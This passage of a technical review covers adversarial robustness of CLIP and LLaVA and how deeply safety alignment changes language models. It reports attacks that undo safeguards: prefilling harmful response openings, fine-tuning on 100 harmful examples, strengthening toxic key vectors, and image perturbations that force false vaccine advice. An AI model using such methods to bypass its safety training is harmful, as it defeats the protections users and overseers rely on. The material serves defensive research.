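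The scheduled runs are evidence against the claim that a robust start is necessary. On Cars, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.10% robust accuracy, versus 68.40% for a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned at a fixed limit, although the CLIP model had seen far more images in pretraining. But on Aircraft, the robust start led by 62.00% to 50.70%. The schedule is also a poor choice for a model that is already robust, if robustness is the aim. It lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy on Aircraft to 49.70%, probably because the first clean epochs removed some of the robustness from pretraining.

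### Single-step attacks from a robust start

The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, replaces the small steps of PGD with a single step of size ε, which saves most of the attack's compute. In training from scratch, this can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* tests whether this also happens in fine-tuning. It starts from robust ImageNet versions of Swin-B and ViT-B and compares FGSM with seven-step PGD on five datasets. Each fine-tuning run updates all the weights, the last layer, the bias terms or small adapters.

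For Swin-B, FGSM took about a quarter of the time, as the K + 1 rule predicts for one step against seven. Averaged over the datasets and the four kinds of fine-tuning, it gave the following differences from PGD:

| Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | +0.35 points | −0.39 points |
| 8/255 | +1.21 points | −1.39 points |

Catastrophic overfitting didn't appear at either limit. On Caltech256, it began at 12/255 when fine-tuning updated all the weights, but didn't occur even at 32/255 when fine-tuning updated only the last layer. Wong's remedy for training from scratch, which starts the single step from a random point, didn't help here. Robust accuracy on Caltech256 at 8/255 averaged 53.28% with the random start and 53.68% without it.

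These figures use each run's most robust epoch, which would hide a late collapse, although the training curves for Caltech256 show none at the usual limits. The comparison with training from scratch is much weaker because it rests on a single network, a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech256 at 8/255. That network remained robust to PGD when trained with PGD, but had almost no robustness to it by the end when trained with FGSM. The fine-tuned networks were transformers, so the difference in stability could come from the architecture as well as the starting weights.

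All the fine-tuned models were also already robust before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether FGSM would be stable when starting from ordinary weights. Raising the perturbation limit gradually might make it safer, because FGSM and PGD find more similar perturbations at small limits. FGSM would then be most accurate early in training, when a model that starts from ordinary weights seems to be most easily damaged.

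## CLIP: short adversarial fine-tuning against adversarial pretraining

Two of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned came from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and texts into vectors (*embeddings*) in a shared space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images to place each picture close to its own caption. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no fine-tuning on examples labelled with those classes.

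Many systems reuse CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, connect it to a language model that can then describe pictures and answer questions about them. These systems also inherit the encoder's weaknesses, and an attack at 4/255 can reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) argues that adversarial fine-tuning for each task would take too much compute, whereas one robust encoder can replace the original in every system that uses it.

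Developers can make an adversarially robust image encoder by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP for a few epochs or by training an encoder adversarially from the start. ΔCLIP, the best-known encoder trained from the start, is far more robust than the fine-tuned ones. But it was also trained on about 2,000 times as many adversarial images, so its greater robustness is weak evidence about the effect of the starting weights.

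### TeCoA and FARE

Let φ(x) be the embedding of image x and ψ(t) the embedding of text t. *TeCoA* (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, treats CLIP as an ordinary classifier and fine-tunes its image encoder on ImageNet. With t_k as the text for class k and y as the correct class, the loss on an image is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}} .$$

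The attack searches for a perturbed image z that no longer matches the text for its class. Training then restores the match while the text encoder stays fixed.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, raise two objections. The loss uses only the texts for ImageNet's classes, so fine-tuning may distort how images relate to other texts. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so fine-tuning can change the lengths of the embeddings arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect LLaVA and similar systems, which use the embeddings without normalizing their length.

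Their alternative, *FARE* (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor texts. If φ₀ is the original encoder, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The new encoder has to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the embedding means a small change in its similarity to every text, not just to ImageNet's class names:

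$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\left(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2\right)} .$$

Both methods take little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues ran two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The K + 1 rule gives a similar figure, since two epochs of 1.28 million images take about 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 epochs on 400 million images. Mao and colleagues originally trained for ten epochs with two attack steps at 1/255, but *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the shorter schedule with the stronger attack works better.

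When Schlarmann and colleagues put the fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else, FARE scored higher than TeCoA on both clean and attacked images. On clean images, LLaVA's average score across two captioning and two question-answering datasets was 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, both fine-tuned at 4/255, and 76.2 with the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 26.3 with FARE, 24.0 with TeCoA and 1.0 with the original CLIP.

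### What FARE preserves

FARE explicitly trains the encoder to refine its existing features. The target for each attacked image is the output that the original CLIP computes for the clean image, so the encoder only has to learn to keep that output stable under attack.

FARE's training target also includes CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP matches a clean picture of a wolf with the text for "husky", FARE trains the new encoder to make the same match under attack. FARE would also preserve biases, such as a reliance on the background, because it uses no labels that could correct them. TeCoA does train with labels, which can correct errors on ImageNet.

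FARE, by contrast, trains the new encoder to reproduce CLIP's original embedding without relying on non-robust features. Suppose one component of that embedding depends on a faint texture that a small perturbation can erase. Once the texture is gone, the new encoder has to predict the component's original value from something more robust, or its output will be off. Nobody seems to have checked how fully this works, for instance by testing the new encoder against universal perturbations built on the original CLIP.

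CLIP also loses some useful features during fine-tuning. FARE compares embeddings only on ImageNet images, and its loss never reaches zero. On satellite photographs, clean zero-shot accuracy fell from 62.6% for the original CLIP to 18.2% after fine-tuning at 4/255.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that keeping embeddings close to CLIP's limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained LLaVA models with robust encoders that didn't have this constraint. They report that, under attack, these models scored on average 28 points higher on a captioning metric and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy than models using encoders designed to replace CLIP directly. But the unconstrained encoders were also adversarially pretrained on web-scale data, so the gain can't be attributed to dropping the constraint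 alone.

### Adversarial pretraining in three stages

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained ΔCLIP with CLIP's own objective, which compares every image in a batch with every caption. With s_ij as the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, N as the batch size and τ as a scaling constant, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

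The first term rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a caption. During ΔCLIP's training, an attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss, and the image encoder learns to lower it.

Most of the training uses small images, which take much less compute. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the K + 1 rule and the number of pixels, in units of one pass over a 224 × 224 image.

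| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Limit | Images processed | Estimated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 2.0 billion |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 1.4 billion |

ΔCLIP was not trained entirely from scratch. Wang, Xie and colleagues first pretrained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, then froze it. The image encoder therefore learned to match text embeddings from ordinary training. TeCoA does much the same, but it uses a thousand class names where ΔCLIP uses captions from a billion-image dataset.

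### Zero-shot results

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested each model with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 4/255, on 1,000 random images per dataset. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The TeCoA and FARE models are the versions fine-tuned at 4/255, and the nine-dataset averages are calculated from the published results.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of nine other datasets | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
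|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 72.7% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 47.8% / 23.3% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 73.0% / 56.3% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's, and their clean accuracy is nearly the same. This test should favour TeCoA, which trained on ImageNet's images and labels and so is not really zero-shot there. On the other datasets, fine-tuning greatly reduced CLIP's clean accuracy, while ΔCLIP matched the original CLIP's clean accuracy on average.

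Cars is the most extreme case, but the choice of web data probably explains part of it. OpenCLIP, a non-robust model trained on a different web dataset, reached 89.6% clean accuracy on Cars, well above the original CLIP. Web data can evidently contain a lot of information about car models, which ImageNet's broad classes don't provide.

EuroSAT's satellite photographs, which are sorted into ten land-use classes, are much further from ordinary photographs. ΔCLIP was less robust than FARE on this dataset, but neither model had useful robustness, since random guessing would score about 10%. Although ΔCLIP was trained on billions of web images, its clean accuracy was also well below the original CLIP's.

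### What else differed

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet, which lacks the diversity of web data. Their paper includes no ablation that separates this explanation from the effect of the starting weights. ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H image encoder with about twice as many parameters as the ViT-L in the TeCoA and FARE models, and its images are 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Half its captions are model-generated. Its training added a captioning loss, which early experiments had shown to improve both clean and robust accuracy, and its last stage used a perturbation limit of 8/255.

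The adversarial phases differ most in length. ΔCLIP processed 5.76 billion images and FARE processed about 2.6 million. By the estimate above, ΔCLIP needed around 7.3 billion passes through its image encoder, about 260 times as many as FARE. Because ΔCLIP's network is also larger, it used roughly 500 times as much compute.

That gap nearly disappears when the original pretraining is counted. FARE's 28 million passes come on top of CLIP's 12.8 billion, while ΔCLIP's 7.3 billion passes go through a network twice the size, making them equivalent to about 15 billion passes through CLIP's. The two routes may therefore take similar total compute, though the clean run behind ΔCLIP's text encoder would add to its total. For a laboratory that is going to train a new CLIP anyway, ΔCLIP's results suggest that using much of the compute on adversarial images may be better.

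An informative comparison would start one ViT-H from clean CLIP weights and another from random weights, then train both adversarially on the same captioned web images. It would need two versions, one with equal adversarial compute and one with equal total compute. Without this comparison, the evidence shows that long adversarial training on diverse data works much better than two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, but not that adversarial training has to begin at the first step of pretraining.

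### Better data for fine-tuning

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, kept the clean CLIP weights as the starting point but changed the fine-tuning data. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on a million captioned web images with CLIP's own contrastive loss. In effect, it continues CLIP's pretraining with perturbed images and a fixed text encoder. The full version adds separate penalties for changes in the model's matching probabilities and in its image embeddings.

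The AdvFLYP experiments used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and a perturbation limit of only 1/255. Average accuracy under AutoAttack over 14 datasets was 32.2% for TeCoA, 34.9% for basic AdvFLYP and 37.7% for the full version. Clean accuracy was 51.4%, 54.3% and 55.8%, in the same order, compared with 62.0% for the original CLIP. AdvFLYP scored higher than TeCoA with slightly fewer training images than ImageNet provides, so the data and loss used for fine-tuning clearly matter.

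Xing, Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that shows where the gain came from. They fine-tuned with the full AdvFLYP loss on ImageNet pictures, each paired with a description written by a language model that can process images. The table also includes PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. All figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 1/255.

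| Fine-tuning data | Average of 14 datasets | ImageNet | Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class labels (PMG-AFT) | 33.9% | 37.2% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet with written descriptions | 36.9% | 34.3% | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| Web images with captions (full AdvFLYP) | 37.7% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 11.5% |

Replacing labels with descriptions added three points on average, while moving from ImageNet to web images added only 0.8. The first gain seems to come from the richer text, since the new loss alone doesn't explain it. With class labels as the only text, CLIP's contrastive loss gave 33.3%, slightly less than PMG-AFT, and adding the embedding penalty to PMG-AFT made no difference. On Cars, though, web images added another 5.3 points, which is consistent with broad data accounting for some of ΔCLIP's lead on that dataset. EuroSAT again gained nothing from web data.

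More web images improved both clean and robust accuracy. With 100,000 pairs instead of a million, full AdvFLYP scored 31.8% under AutoAttack, about six points lower. Xing, Wang and colleagues found no point at which more data stopped helping, so starting from clean CLIP may work much better than it did with a million pairs. We can't tell from their results how much of the gap to ΔCLIP more data would close. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, full AdvFLYP's average robust accuracy was only 4.0%, but the small model had trained at 1/255.

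The ablation of the penalties is also relevant to the objection from Malik and colleagues. Penalising changes in the embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy at about 35%. Staying close to the original embeddings therefore didn't limit robustness here, although it might if larger perturbations were allowed.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why richer text helps. Earlier methods perturb an image until it no longer matches one fixed phrase, such as "a photo of a dog". For images from six animal classes, every perturbation lowered the image's similarity to the fixed phrase, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to detailed descriptions. That fell to 28.6% when the measure also compared the descriptions with parts of the image. Some attacked images matched the descriptions better than the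 originals did.

An encoder trained on images perturbed against a single phrase learns to resist attacks on that phrase more than attacks on the concept it describes, such as a dog. SAFT instead perturbs each image against the average of several generated descriptions, after filtering out those that don't fit the class. It raised average robust accuracy on 15 zero-shot datasets by at least 3.85% over earlier fine-tuning methods. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on fine-tuning, and uses the original text encoder to limit how each image's embedding may change.

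### AdvXL and cheap adversarial pretraining

ΔCLIP's low-resolution first stage comes partly from AdvXL, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to make adversarial training practical for very large models. They do most of the training on small images, which takes less compute, then switch to shorter, more intensive adversarial training on full-size images.

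Wang, Li and colleagues report training one of their models in three phases, with 5.12 billion images at a width of 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. The attack apparently used two steps in the first phase and three afterwards. The second and third phases are the size of 30 and 5 epochs of ImageNet, the dataset AdvXL uses for fine-tuning.

By the same estimate as for ΔCLIP, the whole run takes the equivalent of about 2.4 billion passes at 224 pixels. The first phase accounts for about nine tenths of this. It would have taken 15 billion passes at full resolution, so using small images cut its compute by a factor of about seven.

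This model reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the second figure is 11.4 points above the previous record. The RobustBench ranking in the section on full-length ImageNet training doesn't include this model. Its scores aren't comparable with ΔCLIP's zero-shot results because AdvXL trained on ImageNet's labels.

AdvXL combines the two routes by using adversarial training for both pretraining and fine-tuning. To see what such pretraining adds, Malik and colleagues learned a linear map from the embeddings of several robust encoders to CLIP's and tested zero-shot accuracy under attack. Large AdvXL encoders transferred well to many datasets, while encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that image-text pretraining matters, not just scale, but the AdvXL encoders they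 tested were also much larger than most of the others.

### Adversarial training inside LLaVA

Even with a robust encoder, the language model has been trained only on clean images. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore also applied adversarial training to *instruction tuning*, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions about pictures. The attacker perturbs the picture so that the model predicts the wrong next word, and the model learns to give the correct answer anyway. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model "completely crashed", but with ΔCLIP it became more robust.

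They give no figures for the crash. Malik and colleagues report a similar contrast. Adversarial training made a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP worse on both clean and attacked images, but when the model started with a robust encoder, the training raised captioning scores by 1.9 points and question-answering accuracy by 4.3%.

The likely reason is that the rest of the system can't compensate for a non-robust encoder. Malik and colleagues describe training the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, which suggests the encoder stayed fixed. Wang, Xie and colleagues did update the encoder, but at a twentieth of the base learning rate. In both cases, an attack could change the embeddings so much that the language model had little reliable information to learn from, as happens when only a classifier's last layer is trained on non-robust features.

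This supports starting from a robust encoder, but not training one from scratch. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried adversarial instruction tuning only with ordinary CLIP and ΔCLIP, so it might also work with TeCoA or FARE. They also don't mention gradually raising the perturbation limit, which prevented some failures of ordinary CLIP models in image classification.

Their main LLaVA results show the effects of the encoder and of adversarial instruction tuning separately. ΔLLaVA uses the ΔCLIP encoder with ordinary instruction tuning, and Δ²LLaVA adds adversarial instruction tuning, at 8/255 in these results. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

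| Model | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the gain at 4/255 came with the new encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning helped mainly at 8/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points.

The order reversed in a test with larger perturbations, where the attacker tried to make the model output one of six chosen sentences, such as false advice about vaccines. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of 60 attempts on LLaVA with FARE, 55% on ΔLLaVA and 3.3% on Δ²LLaVA. This perturbation size is twice the largest limit in ΔCLIP's pretraining, and adversarial pretraining of the encoder gave little protection against it without adversarial instruction tuning.

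## Language models: what alignment fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model

FARE trained CLIP to keep its original embeddings stable under attack. Many researchers take a similar view of language model alignment, in which pretraining supplies the knowledge and abilities and post-training mostly selects how the model uses them. Measurements support this fairly well for style and refusals, but less well for mathematics. Small changes let alignment be done with little training, but this is also a drawback for safety because the alignment may be just as easy to undo.

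### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*. It holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a strong pretrained model.

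To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, each with a prompt and a response, and used no reinforcement learning. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They took 750 examples from question-and-answer forums, wikiHow and a creative-writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

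Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, training on better responses and more varied prompts helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

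A thousand good examples can teach a model to behave like an assistant, but the LIMA experiment doesn't show that alignment consists only of format. Raters' preferences are a weak test of knowledge, and they preferred GPT-4's responses to LIMA's in 57% of comparisons. The evidence on safety is even weaker, because the training set contained only 13 safety-related examples and LIMA responded safely to just six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

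### Shifts in the next token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their aligned versions. They had the aligned model write a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same top choice of token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. At 92.2% of positions, the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that differed mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while tokens with factual content usually matched. The models also differed less as the response went on.

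Lin and colleagues then tried to get aligned behaviour without changing any weights, by giving base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers. On the researchers' own test set, the prompted base models matched or beat the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. The base models evidently already had most of the abilities that the test required.

However, the share of changed tokens understates the change in behaviour. At every position, the base model is given the aligned model's preceding text, so its own early differences do not carry forward. If it wrote the whole response itself, one different token near the start could lead to a completely different answer. Changing "Sure" to "cannot" affects one token but determines whether the model helps with a harmful request.

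### How much information adaptation needs

Critics have objected that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of a program. For a model with weights θ and a task T, the complexity of reaching a score δ is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

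The program P can use the model and may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that pretrained models need only short programs to do well on many otherwise complex tasks.

Very short programs can greatly improve a pretrained model's performance. The pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% at best, compared with 67.6% for its pretrained version. The small amount of information in the program is useful only because pretraining has already supplied so much.

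Program length is still a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, since one sentence in a prompt can alter everything a model writes. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist.

### Mathematics and reinforcement learning

The same study contains some of the best evidence that post-training can do more than select a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. That score required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, or roughly 16 bits per parameter, which is enough to replace all the weights. They reached 82.8% from the post-trained SmolLM3, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

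They interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to access. That may explain the part of the score that the pretrained model could also reach, but not the other 24 points. Post-training may have taught the model some mathematics, although the post-training data also included GSM8K training problems. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Nathan Lambert, had already objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a small number of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that very high scores may require much more information.

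*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a stricter test, which allows changes only to the model's output layer. These changes were enough for safety and for removing toxicity, but left a gap on the math benchmark GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that training only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so failing this test doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing. The contrast between refusals and mathematics is still informative, because the same restriction applied to both.

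A short comparison suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' token test to models trained on reasoning problems. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, shifted substantially fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did. One might expect reinforcement learning to change a model more deeply, since it can reward solutions that appear in no training example.

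Long reinforcement learning could change a model's abilities considerably without many token shifts, but none of these measurements establishes that it does. Many small updates can add up, and a model can combine familiar tokens into a line of reasoning that it would almost never have produced before. The token test would miss much of that because it checks only whether each token was plausible given the ones already written.

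### A bypass around toxic output

Token comparisons don't show what happens inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from before the era of chat assistants. Each of its 24 layers contains a block that adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the model's internal state x:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

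The *value vector* v_i makes certain words more likely. The *key vector* k_i and the activation function σ determine how strongly the block uses it for a given x. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Several promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final internal state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

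They then fine-tuned the model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts. If y₊ is the non-toxic text, y₋ the toxic one and π_ref the original model, the loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-)}\right)\right].$$

In this formula, σ is the logistic function. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell by more than half, but the value vectors that promote toxic words hardly changed. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, away from the regions that activate the toxic key vectors.

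To confirm this, Lee and colleagues strengthened seven of those key vectors in the fine-tuned model. The toxicity came back. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.)

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors strengthened | 0.458 | 23.30 |

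Like feature purification, DPO changed the existing weights only slightly, but it left the unwanted feature intact and bypassed it. Lee and colleagues suspect this is partly because DPO discourages large departures from the original model. A method without that restraint might change more.

GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and toxic wording is a simpler target than most alignment goals. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises other interpretability studies suggesting that safety behaviour may depend on a few directions in a model's internal state or on small circuits. These findings are compatible with a bypass, but they don't show that the same mechanism operates in larger models.

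### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the start of a response. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When its responses had to begin with a short refusal such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that refusals usually continue as refusals.

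Safety training can exploit this. Let h be a harmful response to a request x, and h₁ its first token. Then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can make a whole harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening. The probability of the rest, given that opening, can stay high, so the model may carry on with a harmful answer once it has begun one. Ordinary training data do little to prevent this, because people don't write examples in which an assistant starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning also does little to correct it, because a model that nearly always refuses at once rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from.

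To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each token of harmful responses. The predictions differed by far the most in the first few tokens. When they made Llama-2-7B-Chat start from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates, and again changed the predictions for the first few tokens most.

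The model may still detect harm later in a response, even if this doesn't change its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless responses become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as they get longer. The difference is clearest when the researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training may therefore have a shallow effect on the output but a deeper one on the model's internal representations.

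### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on *safety recovery examples*, which begin with part of a harmful response and then switch to a refusal r. In half the examples, the refusal comes immediately. In the other half, it follows k harmful tokens, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100. The objective also includes ordinary requests x′ with the model's original answers y′:

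$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right].$$

They used only 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2. Meta had not released the alignment pipeline, so they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of repeating its alignment. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Original chat model | With recovery training |
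|---|---|---|
| Response begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a harmful prompt ending | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its robustness improved most against the attack that most resembled the training examples. The automated search still succeeded about half as often as before, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

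For that problem, Qi and colleagues propose a different loss for customers who fine-tune an aligned model. It multiplies the usual gradient for token t by

$$w_t=2\sigma\left(\beta_t\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\right]\right).$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was in the aligned model. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner, so the first five tokens get larger values. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this loss, but it gives no protection once someone has the model's weights and can choose a different loss.

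Later work extends the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and compares the result with standard DPO. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens, averaged over tokens 20 to 100, rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes an adversarial version of recovery training. It looks for the partial response from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, rather than choosing one at random, and trains the model to refuse from there.

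### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation of why alignment is easy to undo. They argue that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their derivation treats the model as a data compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits, because the ideal code length is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. Ji and colleagues arrange possible responses as a tree of tokens and assume that a model of limited size can represent only the upper levels. For several datasets together, the model's probabilities are averages weighted by dataset size:

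$$p^{D}=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data. With γ_i as a normalised measure of how badly the model compresses dataset i, they derive that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

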